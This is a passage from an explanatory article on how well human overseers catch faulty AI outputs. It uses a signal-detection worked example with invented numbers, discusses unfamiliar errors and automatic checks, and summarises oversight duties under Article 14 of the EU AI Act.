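Instructions help too, if they give people a reason to look. The radiologists in the deepfake study were much more likely to recognise synthetic images once they knew some were present. An instruction to "watch for anything unusual" is less specific, and people may stop following it after a few hundred ordinary outputs.

### What an overseer could catch

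In 2024, Langer and colleagues applied signal detection theory to human oversight of AI, in which a person looks for faulty outputs as a radiologist looks for tumours.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 30 contain a serious error. An overseer flags 70% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones, the same rates as the radiologists had for planted mammograms in a working clinic:

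| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 1,994 | 2,015 |
| Passed | 9 | 7,976 | 7,985 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 96 is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, all of them will take 168 hours, or eight hours for every error found. This may be worthwhile if an error could kill someone, but an organisation that does not want to spend the time will be tempted to tell its overseer to flag less.

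The overseer is still much better than chance, since 2,015 outputs picked at random would include only about six of the errors. But the 70% hit rate is an average, and the overseer could be much worse at catching some kinds of error. Suppose the rate applies to 20 familiar errors, while the other ten are so unfamiliar that the overseer can't tell them from sound outputs. The overseer will then flag 14 of the familiar errors and, by luck, two of the unfamiliar ones. It would still score 70% on a test that used only familiar kinds of planted errors.

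Adding an automatic check that catches 18 of the 20 familiar errors and raises 100 false alarms would increase the number of errors caught from 16 to about 21, if the overseer reviews everything else as before. The overseer would still catch only two of the ten unfamiliar errors. The check could help with those only indirectly, by giving the overseer more time to examine the remaining outputs or look for new kinds of fault.

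These numbers are invented, and the main dispute is whether real overseers do so badly with unfamiliar errors. The radiologists who looked for fake X-rays had some ability to recognise them, so a hit rate no better than chance may be too pessimistic. But some errors may be harder to recognise than those fakes, especially if the AI's output looks entirely normal.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for unexpected behaviour, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their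 faces, two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

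Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested stronger measures, including showing how probable each output is, teaching people how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these.

Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An organisation could give its staff training, authority and a stop button without knowing whether they would notice a fault in time to press it. It could measure how well they catch familiar faults by planting known errors in their ordinary work. For unfamiliar faults, it could have an outside team invent errors that the staff have never seen, though these would cover only the kinds of mistake the team could imagine.
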